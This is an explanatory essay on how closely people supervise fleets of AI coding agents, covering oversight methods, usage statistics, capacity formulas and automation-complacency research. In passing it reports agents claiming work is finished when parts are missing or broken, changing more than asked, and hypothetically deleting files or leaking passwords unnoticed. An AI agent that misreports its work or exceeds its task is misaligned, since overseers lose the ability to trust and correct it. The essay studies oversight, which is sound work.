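# When is it safe to stop following the details of what AI agents do?

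## What does it mean to supervise AI agents without following every step?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. Given a bug report, a coding agent searches the program's files for the fault, edits a few lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages, edits again and submits a change to the code. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of developers who run several agents at once, cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words of output for a single request.

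A fleet is several agents working at the same time for one person or team. Long and colleagues describe a developer with three of them, one building a feature for a web page, one fixing a fault on the server and one writing tests. When the agent on the server fault asks a question, the developer answers it while the other two carry on. (Three at once was also the usual number among the 14 developers they interviewed.)

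Direct monitoring means reading or approving an AI agent's individual actions or outputs. A person disengages when they do less of this but remain responsible for everything their agents produce, including the parts they never look at. People disengage because they would rather spend the time on something else. Whether they can do so safely depends on what they stop seeing and what they can still do about the things they miss.

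In an invented example, an engineer has ten coding agents that together produce 200 changes a week. Reading a change carefully takes 12 minutes, so reading them all would take 40 hours, her whole working week. One change in a hundred, or two a week, is harmful because it loses customers' data, say, or opens a security hole. The engineer doesn't know this rate and can only estimate it by checking changes. If she checks fewer of them, her estimate gets less reliable, and she has less to go on when deciding how many to check.

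### Four ways to supervise

The engineer has four ways to supervise her agents, and she can mix them.

She can approve each action. Before the agent runs a command or edits a file, it shows her what it is about to do and waits for a yes or a no, so a harmful step needs her consent. But she has to be there the whole time. If each of her 200 changes took a dozen actions, she would face 2,400 requests a week, or one a minute for forty hours, and her agents would sit idle whenever she was away. She would also see the work in fragments, and might approve a run of commands that each look harmless but add up to something she would have refused. Many coding tools have an auto-approve setting that lets an agent act without asking her each time.

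She can instead review finished work. In the talk *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), the president of OpenAI gave startup founders an example of how much an agent can do before that review. One of his engineers had written a design for a complicated optimisation, which he planned to give his team to work on the following week. He gave it to a model and went to sleep. By morning the model had written the code, found that it ran slowly, measured where the time went and reworked it several times. Brockman was describing his own company's product, so he presumably chose one of its better results. The engineer in this example can review the result, plus any record of the night's work he chooses to open. Reviewing the result can catch a fault in the code. It will probably miss a file that the agent deleted elsewhere or a password that it sent to an outside service, because neither action shows up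 in the code change.

Another option is to let the agents run, watch a few signals and step in when needed. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed stepped in most often when an agent had finished, had asked for clarification, had hit an error or was taking far too long (such as more than ten minutes for a deployment that should need two or three). A request for clarification is a form of escalation, in which an agent or an automated check stops and refers a decision to a person. Escalation only works if the person notices, and these developers most often missed the requests and the errors, the two signals that needed an immediate response. They would come back to a session and find it stuck on a question. The more serious weakness, for the engineer with 200 changes, is that a harmful change may set off no alarm, so she sees only that the agent has finished and the tests have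 passed.

Finally, she can let the changes go into use and audit them afterwards, carefully reading a random sample each week. An audit takes little work and gives her an unbiased estimate of how often things go wrong, which the other methods don't give her unless she keeps count. But it is a poor way to stop any particular harmful change, because she will probably not pick it, and if she does, the damage may have begun days earlier. The detection delay is the time between a harmful action and the responsible person learning of it. This delay can run to weeks with an audit, whereas approving each action can reduce it to zero because the person sees the action before it happens.

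### Supervisory control and situation awareness

Engineers encountered this arrangement in aircraft and power plants long before language models existed. *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, 2015) traces the concept of supervisory control to a 1978 work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, which also set out ten levels of automation, from fully manual work to full automation.

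*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives a fuller definition. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, receive information from it and adjust it now and then, while the computer handles the continuous control through its own sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world). The report also describes a variant in which the computer turns a person's commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback to the supervisor, which fairly describes an overnight coding run. Sheridan and Hennessy consider the key feature to be an intelligent computer that stands between the person and the process, "akin to a knowledgeable human staff member". That comparison was generous to the computers of 1984, and it fits a coding agent better than it fit a power plant's control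 system.

Two of their conclusions apply directly to AI agents. First, a supervisory system can never be completely closed, because the person must remain able to set new subgoals. Second, although the person controls less by hand, the system still depends on human decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them. An engineer who hands work to agents therefore needs her judgement as much as before, but has less information to base it on.

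A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) breaks the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. For the engineer, that means deciding what to build, writing the agents' instructions, watching them work, working out what went wrong, stepping in when needed, and writing better instructions the next time. If she disengages by monitoring less, she tends to weaken diagnosis, intervention and learning too, because all three depend on what monitoring turns up, and she may not find out until she needs them.

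Monitoring supplies what researchers call situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. These three parts match a model by the engineer Mica Endsley, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes as the most widely adopted framework for the subject.

The first level, perception, is noticing the relevant facts. A pilot reads the altitude and heading; the engineer sees that one of her agents has finished, changed six files and passed its tests. The second level, comprehension, is understanding what those facts mean together. She understands that the change alters how the program stores dates, and that the billing code reads those dates. The third level, projection, is predicting what will happen next. She foresees that next month's invoices will have the wrong due dates if she lets the change through, and that two other agents now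 writing code for the new format will spread the fault further.

Each level depends on the ones below it, but having the lower ones does not guarantee the higher ones. A status board gives the engineer perception with very little effort. But it can't show her that the billing code reads those dates. She knows that only if she wrote the code, read it, or remembers somebody complaining about it. So an engineer who steps back from the details can keep the first level and lose the other two, and nothing on the board will show her that she has lost them.

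### Leverage, and losing the pulse

In return, she gets leverage, the work completed per hour of the supervisor's attention. If she reads all 200 changes, she spends 40 hours and her leverage is five changes an hour. If she reads 50, picked at random, and lets the rest through, she spends 10 hours and her leverage rises to 20. But on average, one and a half of the week's two harmful changes go out unread, and she no longer knows what three-quarters of the recent changes to her program do. The basic trade-off is that, with a given set of tools, she gains leverage by giving up situation awareness.

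The potential gains are large enough that people will want to give up following every step. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building a software product in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo sums up the division of labour as "Humans steer. Agents execute." The team estimates that building the product this way took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. However, the team was judging its own employer's product, and the estimate measures building time rather than the attention supervisors spent. Even if the work went only three times faster, few managers would turn that down.

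In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a podcast interview of 1 April 2026, Kantrowitz quoted Brockman's earlier prediction that the user will become "CEO of a fleet of hundreds of thousands of agents", will not be "in the weeds" on how the agents solve things, and may feel "like you're losing your pulse on the problem". When Kantrowitz asked whether that was good, Brockman did not dispute the wording and called it "a mixed bag".

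Brockman said that if a user's agent botches a website and customers suffer, the fault lies with the user, who "cannot abdicate responsibility". Kantrowitz objected that being accountable is different from keeping in touch with the work. He was right, since a person can be fully accountable for work they know nothing about, as ministers and chief executives fairly often are. Brockman answered that the two are linked, because a chief executive who drifts too far from the details will not get great results, and that he had never meant ignorance was desirable. A client who hires a general contractor to build a house can leave many details alone, he said, but should still care when one of them is wrong. People should disengage from the "lower-level mechanical things" only because they have "built trust with a system".

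That is a sensible condition, but his answer contained no test for when someone has met it, and nearly all the difficulty is in telling. Trust can feel the same whether it comes from a record of checked work or from a few months in which nothing seemed to go wrong. The record is evidence about the agents, while a few months without apparent problems are mostly evidence that nobody looked.

The size of the fleet also matters. A person who spent one minute on each of 100,000 agents would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to check them all once. Nobody can usefully monitor a fleet that size directly, so the user knows about it only through summaries. Later in the interview, Brockman imagined a morning report on what the agents got done overnight, with a note that an unhappy customer wants to talk to a human. A user who depends on such a report is relying on the system to decide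 what is worth reporting.

Losing the pulse means losing situation awareness of delegated work while still being responsible for it. Disengaging makes this more likely but not certain, because a person who stops reading individual commands can still know from other evidence what the agents are doing overall.

### Keeping the ability to intervene

Disengaging from details is also different from giving up the ability to intervene, although turning on auto-approve can do both. Suppose the engineer turns it on for agents that can only write to a separate copy of the code. She reads none of their commands, but nothing reaches customers until she releases it, and she can throw the whole copy away. If the agents can also update the live service and delete the backups, she reads just as little, but she may have given up the chance to undo a mistake.

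A supervisor who can stop an agent and undo its work still has to know when to do so, which means she can't ignore the work entirely. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter that likens supervisory control to working through "a talented assistant", points out that an operator must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether to intervene. A supervisor who doesn't understand what the agent is doing will intervene at random or, more likely, never.

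Long and colleagues built a tool that plans parallel work, logs each agent's session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. They had 16 developers do matched coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised, on average, one more agent at peak. They also reported better situation awareness and less effort in keeping track, so better tools can ease the trade-off between leverage and awareness. But their sense of control did not improve significantly, nor did their sense of having redirected the agents successfully when they stepped in.

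A study of 16 people doing short tasks could easily have missed a modest improvement, and its findings on control are the developers' own impressions. Still, the result fits Endsley's levels. The researchers, drawing on their interviews with the developers, think that being aware of progress is different from knowing the code well enough to steer the work. They recommend that tools give developers a quick way back from the overview to the code. The engineer with ten agents could know at any moment which of them had finished and still not know which two of the week's 200 changes she should stop.

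## How closely do people watch their agents now, and how many can one person follow?

As people gain experience with agents, they watch individual actions less closely. At one AI company, the agents now write far more than the engineers could read. How many agents one person can follow depends mainly on how long each agent can work alone and how long the person spends on it each time they check on it. With plausible figures, one person can follow about three to six agents.

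### What Claude Code users do

The largest set of records comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the public interface through which other businesses use the company's models. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, and by roughly 750 sessions the share had passed 40%, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. (A turn is the work an agent does between one instruction from the user and the next.)

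Anthropic concludes that experienced users now let the agent run, watch it and step in when something looks wrong, rather than approving every action. If so, the rise in auto-approve is less worrying than it sounds.

The auto-approve figures need careful reading, though, because they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study came out in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have been an enthusiast, averaging about five a day. Users who distrusted the agent may well have given up before then, which would raise the average auto-approve rate even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic also points out, in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code starts with manual approval, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences as they get to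 know the tool.

The interruptions are also weaker evidence of careful watching than they seem. A user who approves each action can refuse any she dislikes, so she rarely needs to interrupt. On auto-approve, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent. People who switched to auto-approve would therefore probably interrupt more often, whether they watched carefully or only glanced over now and then.

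Counting interruptions per turn may also overstate how closely experienced users watch their agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one instruction typically set off about 5 actions in a novice's session and 12 in an expert's. Experts here are people who know the subject of the task, whether or not they have used Claude Code for long. Experienced users interrupt nearly twice as many turns as new users, but if turns lengthen by the same ratio as people get used to the tool, they interrupt less often per action, about once per 130 actions rather than once per 100.

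Complex work gets less human involvement than simple work. According to The Decoder, people had some part in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or opening a file) on the simplest goals and 67% on complex ones. This is partly unavoidable, because a long job has more steps than anyone wants to approve. But it means that about a third of tool calls in complex work, which is probably the hardest to check afterwards, have no human involvement.

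According to a blog post by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. This is mildly reassuring, because users can watch an agent much less closely if it asks about ambiguous instructions. But an agent won't ask about a mistake it hasn't detected, and the developers Long and colleagues interviewed often missed their agents' questions.

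### Have experienced users changed method or stopped looking?

Approvals and interruptions are only part of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the three researchers. The interviews showed four forms of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, monitoring it as it runs and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent begins the work, so a user who has cut back on approvals may have moved some of her effort to the start of the job.

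In the sessions Anthropic studied for its June report, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). This is roughly the division of work one would hope for between a person and a capable assistant. However, an AI model attributed the decisions by reading the transcripts, and a person can make a plan without knowing whether the agent kept to it.

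Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe the developers they studied as aiming for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which saves a lot of reading but is only as reliable as the tests.

A larger survey allows a more direct check of whether experienced users are swapping one kind of oversight for another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how much autonomy they gave their agents, which actions they approved without close review and which safeguards they used. If users are making that swap, the developers who grant more autonomy should report more use of other safeguards, such as tighter limits on access.

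Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers make up for looser review by using more safeguards. They paired each of 11 kinds of development work with each of seven kinds of agent action, and in 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. They also tested 110 pairs for links between autonomy and the use of safeguards, and none was statistically significant. With only 203 people, they could easily have missed weak links, but any consistent effort to compensate should probably have shown up.

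The survey also suggests that developers who review code carefully aren't much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so a developer may review all of the code without knowing which files the agent opened while writing it.

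Developers who had heard about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though part of the explanation could be that heavy users both hear more stories and click through more requests. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers did.

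Some of the answers do support Anthropic. Of the developers surveyed, 57% said they watched their agents' output and stepped in when needed. Their main reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may simply be rare, or people may notice an agent going the wrong way more easily than they notice it doing something dangerous.

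All of this rests on what developers said about themselves. Wu and colleagues threw out almost two-thirds of their 583 submissions, including 251 from people who finished suspiciously fast, and they can't rule out that some careless or machine-written answers got through. They also point out that it is sensible to approve a familiar, harmless action without studying it.

Anthropic is probably right that many experienced users have changed how they oversee their agents. But these figures don't show that the new way catches as many harmful actions as the old one. To show that, someone would have to count the harmful actions in auto-approved sessions and how many of them users stopped. Manually approving every action was also an imperfect check, since people say yes to most permission requests.

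### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's employees have gone further than most of its customers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. The paper draws on the company's staffing and usage records, surveys, calendars, internal messages and 17 interviews.

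The six-to-one ratio is hard to interpret because of how the researchers calculated it. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, they assumed a 40-hour week for every employee, then added up the running time of all agents and subagents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job), leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. An agent and five subagents working in parallel for an hour would therefore count as six hours. The ratio doesn't show how many separate jobs an employee had to keep in mind, and an hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's work.

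About 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Fortune*). Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

That may be true, but the 80% figure could also reflect people who aren't overloaded and whose agents finish quickly. In the February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. If a person with a single agent takes three minutes to read what it did and type the next instruction, that agent spends 80% of its time waiting.

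It is also unclear how much the waiting matters. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the Anthropic report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle coding agent costs very little, so a supervisor who rushes an approval to keep one busy could lose much more than they save.

Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. His examples include writing specifications for runs with several agents, giving agents performance reviews and building an agent to sort requests from other agents. Meta-work includes both supervision and work that replaces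 it. For example, an employee who builds a tool to summarise her agents' work may spend more time managing them than before while reading less of what they do.

Press accounts differ on how long it would take to read everything the agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez says it would fill about half the working week even for non-technical staff, whereas Diario TI says more than half. Wilmers and colleagues say half in their summary, but departments vary widely, and engineering falls entirely outside the range of the others. Hochstein takes the hours below from a chart in the report. The other two columns are calculated from those hours, using a 40-hour week and the report's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute.

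| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

An engineer who read day and night, for all 168 hours of the week, would get through about 40% of her agents' output. Reading all of it would take ten or eleven people working full time.

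The estimate is rough and could be off in either direction. It assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which suits ordinary prose but is too fast for checking code. But much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that hardly anyone needs to see. Even if only a tenth of the engineers' output deserved reading, it would take them 42 hours a week, so they must be choosing what to read or leaving the choice to chance.

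Anthropic is an unusual employer. It makes the agents and gains if other companies follow its example, and one of its employees spoke of "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues present the company as a possible leading indicator but accept that it doesn't represent most firms. Its engineers' figures are best read as showing what happens when people use agents as heavily as they can.

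### Less work, but harder supervision

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half said both, which is close to the 52% expected if the two answers were unrelated (83% of 63%). Developers who reported a lighter workload seem to have found supervision about as demanding as those who didn't.

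The most demanding activities for developers were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and dealing with uncertainty over whether the output was correct and complete (57%). All three get harder with more agents. The agents' reports are only a limited help, because 41% of developers often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

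Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other things were more likely to agree, though Wu and colleagues can't tell which causes which. Still, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced, which would push people to approve code they didn't fully understand even if doing so went against their principles.

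Workers outside software report something similar, although most of them use chatbots rather than agents. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and running prompts again. About 41% said they sometimes handed in AI-generated work they couldn't have explained if asked. The 11-hour figure deserves more doubt than the 41%, because people are poor judges of hours saved and the institute behind the survey is sponsored by Glean, which sells AI tools to companies, whereas few people would falsely admit to handing in work they couldn't explain.

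### The capacity formula

Robotics researchers faced the same problem and worked out a formula for how many robots one operator could handle. It uses neglect time, which is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with an agent before leaving it again.

number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each visit takes the engineer 4 minutes. After she leaves the first agent, she can visit five others before it needs her again, so she can follow six agents (20/4 + 1 = 6).

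This assumes she arrives at each visit already knowing what the agent was doing. In practice she has just come from a different task, and has to remember what she asked for, which approach the agent took and what she was worried about last time. If that takes her 2 minutes, each visit lasts 6 minutes instead of 4, and the number of agents she can follow drops from 6 to 20/6 + 1, or about 4.3. She would probably need more than 2 minutes for a complicated change that she last thought about before lunch.

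Real agents' turns are often much shorter than 20 minutes. In Anthropic's February study, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, a figure that had stayed roughly stable. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, although that threshold had nearly doubled in three months. Anthropic's June study put the average output of a turn at about 2,400 words, which takes almost ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. (The higher figure that Long and colleagues cite, 3,200 words, is for experts' sessions.) Someone who read everything would usually take longer over a turn than the agent did. By the formula, she could then follow just over one agent. This estimate is rough because it compares a median with an average, but even if it is far off, anyone who runs several agents at once is leaving most of their output unread.

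### Why queues break the simple formula

The formula also assumes that the agents need attention one at a time and at regular intervals. But one agent finishes in 3 minutes and another in 50, and sometimes three stop together while the engineer is in a meeting.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, in a 2008 paper on operators who control several drones, dealt with this by adding waiting times to the formula. They described three kinds of wait. One comes from the person's need to get her bearings and respond, like the two minutes above. Another is the queue, when an agent needs her while she is busy with a different one. And an agent may wait because she has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs her at all. They count these waits along with the interaction time:

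number of agents = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The time in the queue depends on how many agents she has, which is the number the formula is supposed to find. Adding agents lengthens the wait, which in turn lowers the number she should have, so the two have to be calculated together.

Standard queueing theory gives the waits, assuming that working times and visit lengths vary randomly around their averages (following an exponential distribution) and that she visits the agents in the order they stop. The table uses the original figures of 20 minutes of work and 4 minutes per visit.

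| Agents | Average time in the queue | Agents working at any moment | Share of her time spent on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 | 47% |
| 4 | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 | 60% |
| 6 | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 | 81% |
| 10 | 16.7 minutes | 4.9 | 98% |

With perfect timing, five of her six agents would be working at any moment, and she would always be busy with the sixth. With random timing, only four are working on average, and she is idle for a fifth of the day, even though agents often have to wait for her at other times. Going from six agents to ten adds less than one working agent on average and leaves her almost no idle time. She can't average more than five working agents no matter how many she starts, because each one needs 4 minutes of her time for every 20 minutes of work.

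The waits also lower the result of the extended formula. With six agents, the average queue is 5.7 minutes and the formula gives 20/9.7 + 1, or about three, so six is too many by this formula. With four agents, the queue is 2.6 minutes and the formula gives 20/6.6 + 1, or almost exactly four, which matches the number of agents. Queues alone therefore cut her capacity from six to four, even if she recovers context instantly. If she also needs the extra 2 minutes per visit, her capacity falls to about three. And if she takes another 5 minutes on average to notice that an agent has stopped, it falls to between two and three.

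The developers Long and colleagues interviewed also usually settled on three agents. The match is partly luck, because the 20 and the 4 are invented, but it suggests that people who settle on three aren't being overly cautious.

The order in which a person answers agents' requests also matters. In a passage of the report that Hochstein quotes, an Anthropic engineer complained that agents make trivial requests sound as urgent as serious problems. The engineer compared this to a child announcing that "it's an emergency that my juice box is opened" while another child is bleeding. If every request sounds urgent, the engineer can only guess which to answer first or take them in order, so a serious problem can wait behind trivial ones.

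A drone left waiting too long can crash, but a coding agent that stops with a question usually just sits idle, so an engineer who starts ten agents may lose little by leaving half of them waiting. She is more likely to start checking each agent less carefully. With five agents in the queue, the obvious way to clear it is to spend one minute on each instead of four. The simple formula then gives a limit of 21 agents (20/1 + 1), whether she has become quicker at checking or has stopped checking.

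Neglect time has a similar weakness. It means how long an agent can work acceptably, but it is easier to measure how long the agent runs before it stops. The two are close for a robot that drives into a wall, but they can differ by hours for an agent that misreads its task in the first ten minutes and then works all night on the wrong thing. If the engineer enters the eight hours the agent ran, and half an hour to check the result in the morning, the formula gives 17 as the number of such agents she can manage. If she enters the true neglect time of ten minutes, it gives one.

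The engineer with ten agents and 200 changes a week has just enough time to supervise them all and read every change. Each agent produces a change every two hours on average, and she needs 12 minutes to read it, so the agent works alone for the other 108 minutes. The formula gives 108/12 + 1, or exactly ten agents. She can keep up only if the changes arrive on schedule, she never has to recover context, and she does no other work, including deciding what the agents should build.

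## What does a supervisor lose by not following the details?

A supervisor who stops following the details can lose her knowledge of the current state of the work, her alertness to rare errors, and the skill to judge the work or take it over. She can lose track of the current state in an afternoon and catch up with an hour's reading. Her skill seems to fade over months, and she may not notice, because she can go on approving work as before.

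### Bainbridge's argument

Psychologists who studied pilots and plant operators described most of these losses long before coding agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Engineers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

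The operator of an automated plant handles the process mainly when something is wrong with it. Unusual faults require actions he rarely takes, so at that moment he needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But he has had less practice than someone who ran the plant by hand every day, because the automation took over the easy cases he would have practised on. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

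She also saw a problem with having an operator monitor the computer. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors and decides faster than he can, he can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why he should have the final say.

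That second problem applies only partly to AI agents now. People often give work to an agent because it is faster or cheaper, and an engineer usually knows things her agent doesn't, such as what the customer really wanted. The problem will get worse as agents improve. The first problem already applies, because her agents fix the routine bugs and pass her the ones they couldn't fix, in code she may not have touched for months.

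### Knowledge of the current state

Bainbridge reports that in plants people ran by hand, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used the time to work out what the readings implied for the next few hours and what they would probably have to do about it. An operator who has to take over suddenly hasn't had that time and must decide on very little information.

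Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in a 1995 experiment on a navigation task. An expert system (a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists) helped people choose a route, and the researchers varied its role from none, to giving advice, to making the whole decision. Then the system failed and people had to choose for themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without the system, and they had lower situation awareness. They knew the basic facts but didn't understand as well what those facts meant. These effects were smaller for people who had shared the decision with the system.

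Endsley and Kiris attribute much of the loss to a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to think about why the other routes are worse, but doesn't have to when a program chooses. An engineer who follows her agents only on a status board is in much the same position as the people who watched the program choose.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes a later experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. When the computer took over choosing between options, people had better situation awareness and a lighter workload, presumably because they had more attention to spare. But when the computer also carried out the chosen actions, people recovered less well after it failed, so being well informed about a process doesn't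 guarantee that someone can take it over quickly.

Short absences may do little harm. In the first of two experiments in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 young adults steered a target, watched gauges and managed fuel on one screen. Eighteen of them did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and then took it back, four times over. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control, but with six people for each automated task, they could have missed a small one. The tasks were also simple enough to learn in a single practice session, so there wasn't much to lose track of in ten minutes. An engineer has much more to catch up on after three agents have spent an afternoon rewriting 30 files.

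### Alertness to rare errors

Even a supervisor who is looking at the work may not see what is wrong with it. Bainbridge cites studies from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings at intervals, but she says this didn't work reliably because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A developer who clicks "yes" to an agent's fortieth permission request of the day may likewise not notice what she is approving.

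Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while the automation monitored for malfunctions.

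The second experiment in the 1992 report has almost the same design, with 24 people, and is described in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten minutes, and the person had to catch any that the automation didn't correct by pressing a key within ten seconds. For half the people, the automation's performance stayed constant: it always corrected 14 of the 16 for some and nine for others. For the other half, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the automation wasn't completely reliable and that they had to watch for anything it missed.

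People whose automation kept changing were soon catching more than 80% of the failures, while people whose automation was constant caught far fewer and didn't improve as the sessions went on. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so each person had to watch the gauges alone. The people used to constant automation did better than before, but they still didn't catch up with the others.

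In the 1993 paper, the gap opened after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly every failure however the automation behaved, and the gap disappeared. So people doing all three tasks could see the failures, but missed them because they were attending to the steering and the fuel.

This could have been a sensible use of limited attention, since the researchers had also told them to focus on those two tasks. The best evidence against this comes from comparing the two kinds of constant automation. One left two failures to catch in every ten minutes and the other left seven. People dividing their attention sensibly should have checked the worse system more carefully and caught a larger share of its failures, but the 1992 report found no significant difference. The comparison is weak because each group probably had only six people, but it suggests that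 people settled on a level of checking early and kept to it whether or not it suited the system. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people fix their opinion of a device when they first encounter it, and that each similar encounter then reinforces that opinion.

This is a problem for anyone who supervises several dependable agents. The agents behave consistently, which is what made people careless in the experiment, and the supervisor is doing several things at once. Failures are also much rarer than in the simulator, where people missed ones that came every few minutes. The engineer with 200 changes a week, two of them harmful, would come across a harmful one about once every 20 hours of reading.

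Suppose that she spots 80% of the harmful changes she reads when she is alert, and 30% when she has grown complacent. (Both figures are invented.)

| How she reads | Hours a week | Harmful changes missed a week |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 changes, alert | 40 | 0.4 |
| All 200 changes, complacent | 40 | 1.4 |
| 50 changes at random, alert | 10 | 1.6 |

If a supervisor reads every change complacently instead of reading a quarter of them alertly, she spends 30 more hours a week and catches one more harmful change every five weeks. Her records would show that she had reviewed every change.

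Automation can also hide the signs of trouble. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is too large for it to handle. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Similarly, a coding agent that meets a broken component will often work around it and finish the task, so the engineer learns about the broken component later, if at all.

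### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 if it worsened with every increase.

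Across the experiments, the correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and performance averaged 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over by hand. For situation awareness, the average was −0.29. More automation tended to help people until it failed, and then leave them worse off. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall.

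They found that the harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose what to do. A tool that points out a suspicious line of code is on the safer side, but an agent that decides how to fix the line and then fixes it is well past that point.

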